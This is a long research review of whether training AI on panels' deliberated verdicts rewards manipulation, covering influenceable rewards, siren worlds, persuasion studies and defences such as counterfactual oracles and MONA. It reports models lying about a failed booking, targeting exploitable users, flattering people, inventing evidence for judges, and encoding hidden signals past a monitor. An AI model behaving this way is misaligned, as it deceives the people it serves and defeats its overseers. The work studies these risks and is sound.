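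Even asking for an opinion can change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people's preferences depended on the order of the questions and on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. Making a choice can also change what people prefer, most often when their preferences were initially weak. An AI that asks undecided panellists for an early show of hands might therefore shift their final scores.

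Human moderators have the same opportunities to steer a deliberation, but the organizers of deliberative polls train them to keep their views to themselves. Reinforcement learning would train an AI to use whichever opportunities raise its score.

### A model of people who can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the standard of success stays fixed. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The AI looks for a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that maximizes total reward.

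Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the standard change as well. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's action *a* can change both the world, *s*, and the person:

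(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a

So the same step can earn different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that the AI's actions could produce.

In their example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories that will turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he were to become a believer, so he rates the first exposure −100. Once he believes, he wants to see them always and rates each further exposure +100. Three exposures therefore earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone earns 0 and the AI has at least three steps, it will convert him if it maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step.

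Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that might fix this by changing which version of Bob does the rating, and they find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the person ends up approving of |
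| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Ignores improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Rules out teaching, and often everything except doing nothing |
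| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still influence people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | One dissenting version can block a legitimate change |

Reward based on a person's initial preferences can still favor influencing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

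A deliberated verdict is a kind of final reward, because panellists score the essay after it has influenced them. The problem isn't new, since Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human preferences to the same objective. The developer could instead use the panellists' first private scores, which would be closer to initial reward. Those scores would exclude any influence during the discussion, but they would also miss the objections that made the discussion worthwhile.

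A longer deliberation allows more kinds of influence, and makes it worthwhile for the AI to accept a low rating now for higher ratings later, as with Bob. But more time can also reveal the downsides of influence. Clickbait gets clicks at first but eventually loses readers' trust, so an AI rewarded over a longer period has a reason to avoid it. A second score a month later might likewise penalize flattery that has worn off, but not influence that lasts.

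Lasting influence could also affect later panels. If a widely used model has changed what people think, a new random sample will include some of those people, and they may approve of the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Carroll and colleagues studied influence on one person at a time, and looks instead at whole populations whose norms are changing.

The examples show that each objective can fail, but they are too small to show how often it would fail in practice or whether training would produce the policy that exploits it. They still give reason to doubt that choosing a better time to take the score would remove the problem.

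### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined what might happen if people searched all possible futures for the one they liked best. Christiano's 2012 scheme for idealized reflection gave him the idea. In Armstrong's thought experiment, a malicious AI designs futures for people to inspect, and any future they approve will come about. The AI offers them a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. It may look strange at first, but an inspector wants it more as he reflects on it, because he seems to understand his own values better and every doubt leads to a satisfying new insight.

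If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible future will find them even without a malicious AI. Armstrong expects the top of the ranking to consist mostly of "marketing worlds", which needn't hide anything evil but have been selected for how good they look. A truly good world would be unlikely to rank first, because it would be less optimized for looking good. Adding more checks doesn't solve this. If candidates have to pass an automated test and then a human inspection, the winner is whatever does best at passing both. A reward model followed by a panel works in much the same way.

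Armstrong is claiming that P in the earlier formula has a heavy tail. An essay has far less room for hidden horrors than a universe, and nobody knows whether a few thousand words could captivate twelve people who can argue with each other. The thought experiment does show that a panel's sense of growing insight isn't proof that it is getting closer to the truth.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less, for example by choosing at random among acceptable futures. He also suggests considering only the futures that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions. That leaves about 33 million, which he thinks is probably too few to include a marketing world. One critic replied that choosing a future that looks less good doesn't make it better in other respects. Similarly, in the simple model, a random acceptable essay is less persuasive than the winner but also less well reasoned.

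### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that developers should train AIs to be plausible at all. He argues that people who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as analytic, continental or non-Western philosophy, depending on the path they take. If so, a model that learns to write what people find plausible may lead them to any of several views, with little assurance that the one they reach is true.

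Dai would rather train an AI in some other way, have independent reasons to think it is good at philosophy, and use the plausibility of its answers only to detect errors. The model wouldn't have learned to satisfy a panel, so the panel's judgment could still serve as a check on it. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an AI is good at philosophy without relying on human judgment, so his plan is more useful as a criticism of the proposal than as a replacement for it.

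Dai also thinks people may be unsafe judges even when nobody deceives them. Image classifiers can fail badly on pictures slightly altered to fool them, or on pictures unlike those they learned from, and he sees no reason to assume that human values are free of similar weaknesses. Careful reasoning might protect people, but it could itself be vulnerable to arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. A panel that never meets such an argument in ordinary life might meet one after a model has produced millions of essays and kept producing the kinds that scored highest.

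Carl Shulman, whose optimism Dai was questioning, expects trustworthy AI to make cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting much easier, and to bring people's views closer together on philosophy as well as science. Dai replied that people understand scientific progress far better than philosophical progress, so it would be surprising if the same methods worked equally well in both fields.

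### Asking people what counts as manipulation

If the AI asks the panellists whether a way of presenting the essay would manipulate them, the question may itself manipulate them, as Carlsmith points out. An advanced AI might foresee that people will approve if it explains the case one way and object if it explains it another. It has to choose one of these explanations, and its choice largely determines their answer.

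Suppose an AI asks a panel whether it may say that a pig "received" a life. The panel will probably accept the phrase if the AI describes it as a vivid way of saying that the pig was born, but may refuse if the AI says it assumes there was someone to receive the life. Both descriptions are true. An AI that couldn't predict the panel's reaction could choose either in good faith, but one that can predict it will know how its choice affects the panel's decision.

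Carlsmith considers this urgent because systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs could be an existential catastrophe. Some problems can wait until people have better AIs to help, but the AIs that people rely on for help with manipulation could manipulate them.

### Easier to judge than to write

Carlsmith also sees reason for hope, because people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. He wants to use this ability to train AIs. For example, a panellist who would never have thought of the comparison with parents and children can still see why it matters.

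But the relevant comparison is between creating a flaw that people miss and finding that flaw, not between writing a good essay and judging it. An essay can use "good for the pig" in one sense on page two and another on page nine, and the panel has to notice the change. Because one such flaw is enough, the panel has to check every step. The panel therefore has the greatest advantage when each step is easy to check, but the AI may have the advantage when the outcome depends on how compelling a comparison feels.

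Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that models in a study of political persuasion mostly used politeness and evidence, but they had been instructed to make a respectful, reasoned case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that models can also persuade people of things that aren't true.

Carlsmith's other reason for hope is that AIs won't optimize without limit. An AI's idea of honesty only has to withstand the pressure the AI puts on it, and that pressure is lower if the AI treats honesty as a limit on its behavior instead of trying to be as honest as possible. Training on panels would also be limited, because the AI can be rewarded only for what it happens to write and the reward model learns from a few thousand verdicts at most. That is probably enough for the reward model to pick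 up a common weakness for certain phrases, but not a strategy for winning over a particular panellist.

This is a good reason to doubt that training would soon produce anything like a siren world. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that training would produce ordinary steering, since picking the highest-scoring of just 100 essays was enough to make persuasion account for half the winner's score. The limits may also weaken as models improve, because a model that already understands persuasion needs fewer rewarded examples to start using it.

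### What separates steering from teaching?

A good essay should change its readers' minds. If the pig essay had itself raised the comparison with parents and answered it well, the panel would have scored it higher because the AI had taught them something. A developer would want to reward that kind of influence.

The numbers in the formal model aren't enough to make this distinction. In a version with piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, Bob hates the first lesson and gives it −100, then comes to love playing and gives each later lesson +100. The mathematics is the same, but many people would approve of this influence. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about changing the story, and accept that somebody has to judge which influences are legitimate. They take some comfort in knowing that people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory.

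Checking that an AI's statements are true isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because a selection of true facts can mislead. Another test is whether people approve of the influence once they understand it. If the panellists lowered their score after someone explained how "received" had affected them, the word had probably steered them. But approval can depend on when people are asked. Bob would approve of his conversion afterwards, though before his first lesson he would have refused the piano. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI developers should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that this requires understanding what caused the changes. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to stay coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected against manipulation. Their list is sensible, but we can't apply the last item without already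 knowing what manipulation is.

The formula S = Q + P suggests a more useful test, which is whether the same influence would have worked equally well for a bad argument. Flattery and exhaustion would have, but a clear explanation of why the usual answer to the Linda puzzle is wrong would not, because it persuaded hardly anyone once the experimenters had altered the puzzle. On this test, steering and teaching differ by degree. A vivid account of a pig's suffering may help panellists imagine an interest they had overlooked, as Rawls wanted, but an equally vivid one could make a trivial harm seem serious.

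The test requires some arguments that people already know are bad, such as essays with deliberate mistakes. It doesn't measure how the same presentation affects people's judgments on questions where nobody knows which arguments are bad.

The problem is more serious on the constitutive reading, which defines the right answer as whatever people would endorse after suitable reflection. Suitable reflection has to exclude steering, but defining steering as influence that leads people away from the right answer would be circular. People who hold this view have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before the panel meets, because afterwards the AI may have influenced what the panel approves of.

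## What evidence is there that AI systems mislead or sway their judges?

Researchers have trained models on people's approval and checked whether the answers became more misleading. They have also instructed models to persuade people and measured how much their opinions changed. Both kinds of experiment have found large effects, although the best-known training experiment had serious flaws. In nearly all of them, people judged alone and within minutes, so they are weaker evidence about a panel that argues for two days. There is less evidence about AI in group discussions.

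### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using tasks with known answers, so they could compare evaluators' approval with correctness. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

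| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

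Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the reading task, the trained model got better at inventing evidence, and one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. They spent slightly longer evaluating the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

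In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only favor answers that sounded right. When they gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, the language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was meant to imitate real conditions, in which judges can't check everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

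This is a strong objection to treating the result as typical of ordinary training. The human data still count, because real evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Carroll also worked on one of the main experiments showing that models learn to manipulate simulated users, so he isn't dismissing the risk.

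The objection is less reassuring for philosophy. Once the reward model could see the passage, answering correctly was a good way to earn a high score. A panel judging the pig essay has no passage to consult. It can check whether the essay contradicts itself, but neither the panel nor the reward model that learns from it can look up whether the conclusion is true. Chandna and colleagues reasonably call the missing passage a bug in a reading test, but having nothing to check the answer against is partly the normal situation for conceptual questions.

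*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some direct support for this worry. Before training on human feedback, the AI assistant in its experiment claimed that a product had a certain feature in 11.8% of cases where it knew the feature was absent, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature. Training increased such claims significantly more when the assistant had no information. A missing fact about a product differs from a question that nobody knows how to settle, but in both cases the model can sound confident without contradicting anything it knows.

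### Training on what users like

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, a chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

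When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change. Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip, for example, by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

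The users were artificial, and the experimenters deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such people are. But they do show that training can lead a model to find a small, exploitable minority without anyone intending it. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who read the reasoning might have found it benign.

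*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found smaller and less consistent effects. El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience of 20 people preferred. Misleading or harmful content usually became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but in the other's it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Misrepresentation in the second model's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the pitches that model wrote after training, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons, so what it learned from simulated customers carried over to human ones.

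Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings taught a shopping chatbot to exaggerate and made chatbots worse advisers on restaurants and online courses. A model trained only on shopping conversations also did worse on general tests of truthfulness. A developer who rewards essays on the ethics of eating pigs therefore can't assume that any bad habits the model learns will be limited to that topic.

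### Flattery in ChatGPT

The clearest case outside an experiment is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update reached users on April 25, 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. The updated model also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act impulsively.

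The update included several changes, among them an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

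Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend much longer with each model, said the new model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is modest evidence for slower judgment, since the people who looked most carefully noticed something that the quick ratings didn't show. But they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company also published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

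Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will make a model more agreeable. In the simplest case of their model, a share *p* of the answers initially agree with a user's false belief, and each of those answers gets a reward *g* higher than an answer that corrects the user. If *β* measures how hard training pushes for reward, the share of agreeing answers becomes

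p × e^(βg) / (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

If 10% of the answers agree with false beliefs at first and *βg* is 2, training raises the share to about 45%, even though nobody rewarded false beliefs directly. The share stays at 10% if agreeing earns no extra reward, and it stays at zero if the model never agrees with false beliefs to begin with. When rewards vary within each group of answers, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can raise the share even if agreeing answers don't score higher on average.

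Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments. For the pig essay, the relevant belief would be the panel's own. If most panellists eat pork and score an essay slightly higher for approving of it, training will amplify that preference. Two days of discussion would help by shrinking *g*, but panellists who all share the preference may never notice it.

### Persuasion in conversation

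In persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI to change people's minds. The results therefore show what a model can do when told to persuade, not what it would learn from a panel's scores. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Better instructions made the models up to 27% more persuasive, and additional training up to 51%. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

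That is an awkward combination for a developer who rewards persuasion, even unintentionally. The score would rise while the answers got worse.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how many more points each type of persuader moved them than a chat about a non-political topic did.

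| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The coaching then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

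In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 that they could keep or give to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity. The AI therefore affected what people did with money as well as how they answered a questionnaire.

The AI moved people's policy views by about 13 points in a quarter of an hour. In the Manchester deliberative poll, a weekend of deliberation moved average support for harsher punishment by about 6 points on an equivalent scale. The comparison is rough, because the Manchester participants heard both sides, and arguments in opposite directions partly cancel out. But it suggests that a one-sided AI could easily have more influence on a panel's average than the deliberation meant to correct it.

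### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

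Across groups of persuaders, the number of false claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so much of the AI's influence looks more like steering than teaching. But the evidence is only correlational, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each extra claim persuades people a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

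A panel with a briefing and an animal scientist would catch more of the false claims than someone chatting alone. The panel might do less well against many philosophical considerations at once, because an expert can't look most of them up. Twelve people can divide the checking, but the AI can produce more considerations in a few seconds than they can discuss in an afternoon.

### Do time, warnings or knowledge help?

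Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the first experiments and five months after the one with canvassers. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

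A panel that votes at the end of its second day would probably score the essay before much of the persuasion had faded, although this study didn't measure anyone at two days. Waiting several months would remove most of the AI's influence, but it might also remove what the panel had learned from good arguments. Changes in policy views in the Dallas deliberative poll faded similarly after balanced discussion, so fading doesn't show that the original change was a mistake.

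Telling people that they are reading an AI's words may not make them much harder to persuade. Participants in these experiments didn't know whether their partner was human, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. People who see only a label don't learn what to look out for. Panellists who had learned that long lists of claims are persuasive even when the claims are false might do better, but the labelling result isn't evidence either way.

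AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who were better informed about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who were less informed (7.0 points). This supports giving panels a briefing, though people who already know a lot about an issue may differ from others in many ways a briefing can't reproduce.

The evidence on whether more time helps people judge well is indirect. The slower AI was less persuasive, perhaps because people had more chance to think of objections, but it also wrote less, which could also explain the difference. The fast AI's effect didn't fade sooner than the human persuaders' effect, as it should have if people had accepted the AI's claims without much thought. Wen and colleagues gave all their evaluators the same few minutes for each task. Neither experiment compared quick judgments with judgments made after days of reading and discussion,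 which is the comparison the proposal depends on.

### When the AI joins the discussion

If a model writes an essay before it has any contact with its judges, the essay can exploit only weaknesses that many people share. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about them. They make an exception for raters who talk to the model. An AI that answers a panel's questions would learn who is wavering, who likes statistics and who gives in to flattery.

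Suppose that, as in their experiment, 2% of people are easy to exploit. A random panel of twelve would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. If the AI raised that person's score by 3 points and nobody else changed their mind, the panel's average would rise by only 0.25. The others could also talk her out of it. But a panellist whom the AI has persuaded can repeat its arguments to people who would have distrusted them coming from the AI. These persuasion experiments didn't test that, because each participant talked alone with a single persuader.

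The closest evidence about groups comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI whose statements left discussion groups less divided. An AI's drafts can evidently change the position a group reaches, even when the AI represents no side. The machine may have helped people find views they already shared, or it may have led them towards whatever wording was easiest to approve. It was rewarded for people's endorsement, which is consistent with either explanation.

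None of these experiments trained a model on people's deliberated verdicts on philosophical questions and then measured whether the model steered its judges. The experimenters who built a judge from the LMCA ratings have not yet trained a model against it.

The method that Wen and colleagues used could fill this gap. A developer would train one copy of a model on two-minute ratings and another on panels' verdicts. Before and after training, each copy would write essays defending arguments that specialists know to be invalid, such as the one about Aunt Dahlia and Bertie's marriage. New panels would then judge the essays without knowing which copy wrote them. If the panels accepted more of a copy's invalid arguments after training, that copy would have become better at misleading them. Comparing the two copies would show whether rewarding deliberated verdicts had reduced or worsened this problem.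 The test would cover only mistakes that specialists can recognize, and a phrase like "received a life" might mislead them too.

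## Can the deliberation be shielded from the AI it scores?

An organizer who worries that the AI will steer the panel can try to keep the AI's influence out of the deliberation, or at least stop rewarding the AI for it. The most thorough protection is to show the panel nothing the AI wrote.

### Predicting a verdict the AI can't influence

In counterfactual deliberation, the AI predicts what people would conclude without its input. Suppose twelve people spend two days discussing whether it is wrong to eat an animal that would not otherwise have lived. People write the briefing, and the panel never sees an essay by the AI. At the end, the members rate their agreement that it is wrong from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. The AI has separately predicted that average and loses points equal to the square of its error, so it loses 1 point for predicting 5 and none for predicting 6. The AI gains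 nothing by describing the animal's life as a gift, because its words reach only the program that calculates the error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out the idea for oracles, AIs that do nothing but answer questions. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. One version of the rule is

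reward = −I × (F − o)²

Here *o* is the answer, *F* is the true value, and *I* is 1 if the draw hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle does best by giving the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing from an answer that changes what people do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit, so a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but it kept getting the published ones wrong. That would be a defect for an investor, but a developer using a panel wants the network to predict the verdict people would have reached on their own.

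The random draw also saves money. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests consulting people on perhaps 0.001% of decisions and having the AI act on its prediction of their feedback every time. A panel of twelve takes 192 person-hours, which at that rate averages about seven seconds of human time per answer. Since the panel would meet so rarely, it could be much larger or deliberate for months. Christiano expects weak systems to need frequent consultation, while stronger ones could infer from other evidence much of what people would say. He also proposes checking whether the AI or a person better predicts the result of a long deliberation. On the pig question, the AI should at least predict that result better than the two-minute raters.

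The draw that decides which answers are checked has to be unpredictable and happen after the AI has answered, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains. Otherwise, the AI could tell when to expect a check and behave well only then.

This protection limits the AI to what the panel could work out alone. Suppose the AI has found an objection that none of the twelve panelists would think of, and hearing it would have moved their average from 6 to 4. The AI still scores highest by answering 6. If it answers 4, which may well be the better answer, it loses 4 points. Better experts and more time raise the limit, and the simulated centuries of indirect normativity would raise it a great deal, but the AI would still get no credit for insights the panel couldn't reach on its own.

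AI may also influence the panel in other ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first may then predict how people will react to the second's answer. A comment on the *Counterfactual Oracles* post extends the worry to groups that each run their own oracle without coordinating. Panellists who discuss ethics with chatbots at home would create the same problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are missing only from the world model the AI plans with. Users then receive every answer, but the result depends on how accurately that model represents people who haven't heard from the AI.

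Training a model to predict scores between 0 and 10 also doesn't teach it to write essays. For that, a developer could have panels score human-written essays, train a reward model on those scores, and use it to reward the AI. The judge trained on LMCA's ratings comes close to this, since the experts rated critiques without help from that judge. But such a reward model also learns the panels' weaknesses, such as a liking for the word "received". The AI is then rewarded for persuasive wording again, even though no panel has read anything it wrote.

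### Rewarding only some of the AI's effects

If the panel does read the AI's words, the developer can try to reward some of their effects and not others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by drawing a diagram of causes. For an AI that answers a panel's questions, it might look like this:

AI's reply → what the panel understands → score

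AI's reply → how much the panel likes the AI → score

In work on path-specific objectives, the panel's liking for the AI would count as a "delicate" state. Designers can't easily say what its right value is, and an AI that deliberately influences it can easily do harm. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence this state by calculating the score as if the state had developed the way it would after some default action. Suppose a clear reply earns a 5, and the same reply with flattery earns a 7 because it makes the panel like the AI more. If the calculation assumes the liking that would follow a neutral reply, both earn a 5, so training doesn't favor the flattery.

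In the paper's first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path. Taking the long way earns a reward of 1. Pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. With a path-specific objective, which scores the agent as if the person were still standing there, the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the objective removes only the incentive to push.

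Their second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles to people who become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them as a side effect, so the method makes people safe only if such side effects are mostly harmless, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think is hard to prove.

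For a panel, even drawing the diagram is difficult. The word "received" and a good explanation both affect how panellists understand the argument, so the diagram represents both effects with the same arrow. Removing that arrow would also remove the reward for teaching. Someone also has to decide which states are delicate and find a way to observe them, and experiments generally can't isolate effects that unfold over several steps.

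The idea is more practical for parts of the procedure that an organizer can reset. If the AI proposes an order of topics, one panel could follow it while a second panel follows the organizer's standard order, and the second panel's score would set the reward. The AI would then gain nothing by scheduling the hardest objection last. But it would still gain from persuasive wording, and choosing among finished essays by score would still favor the persuasive ones.

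### Judging each step as it comes

An AI that takes part for two days could use the first day to prepare for a higher score on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with rewards that arrive later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it rewards each action as follows:

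reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be. The overseer can look far ahead, but the AI is trained only on the reward for the current step. If the AI praises a wavering panellist on Saturday, an overseer who sees no use in the praise won't reward it, and a higher score on Sunday won't change Saturday's reward.

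In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor almost never penalized this. When the researchers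 changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's decisions got much worse, but those of the model trained with MONA hardly changed.

A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. The agent did this when it was trained to maximize reward over enough future steps, but not when it was trained to maximize reward one step at a time.

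The researchers designed these tasks so that cheating would earn more reward, and the tasks with language models had only two steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a panel would face such schemes. They do show that MONA can prevent a scheme the overseer hasn't noticed, using the same rewards as ordinary training.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the hidden signals came back. So an organizer can't use Sunday's score to approve Saturday's replies. The drawback is that the AI won't learn a line of questioning that looks pointless at first but turns out to be illuminating. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor in other ways.

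MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply, and the AI still has an incentive to win over the overseer. A finished essay is a single step, so MONA wouldn't prevent "received a life" or the choice of the most persuasive essay out of 100.

### Changing what the panel sees

Some simpler precautions need no change to the training algorithm. The easiest is to hide who wrote the essay, so that trust in a company or dislike of AI doesn't affect the score. Panellists may guess anyway, as LMCA's raters often did, and the essay's wording can still influence them.

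To reduce the effect of wording on the scores, a second writer can paraphrase the essay before the panel reads it, changing "the pig received a life" to "the pig was born", for example. If several panels read different paraphrases and the developer averages their scores, no single paraphraser's habits will matter much. But the model then earns little for writing clearly, which is a virtue in an argument, and it may lose points for a paraphraser's mistakes.

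Paraphrasing also doesn't remove some kinds of steering. If the essay omits the slaughterhouse, a faithful paraphrase will omit it too. The loan experiment suggests that removing even a single fact is difficult, because the rewritten applications still conveyed nationality through what they emphasized. Over many rounds, training would favor whatever persuasion remains after paraphrasing.

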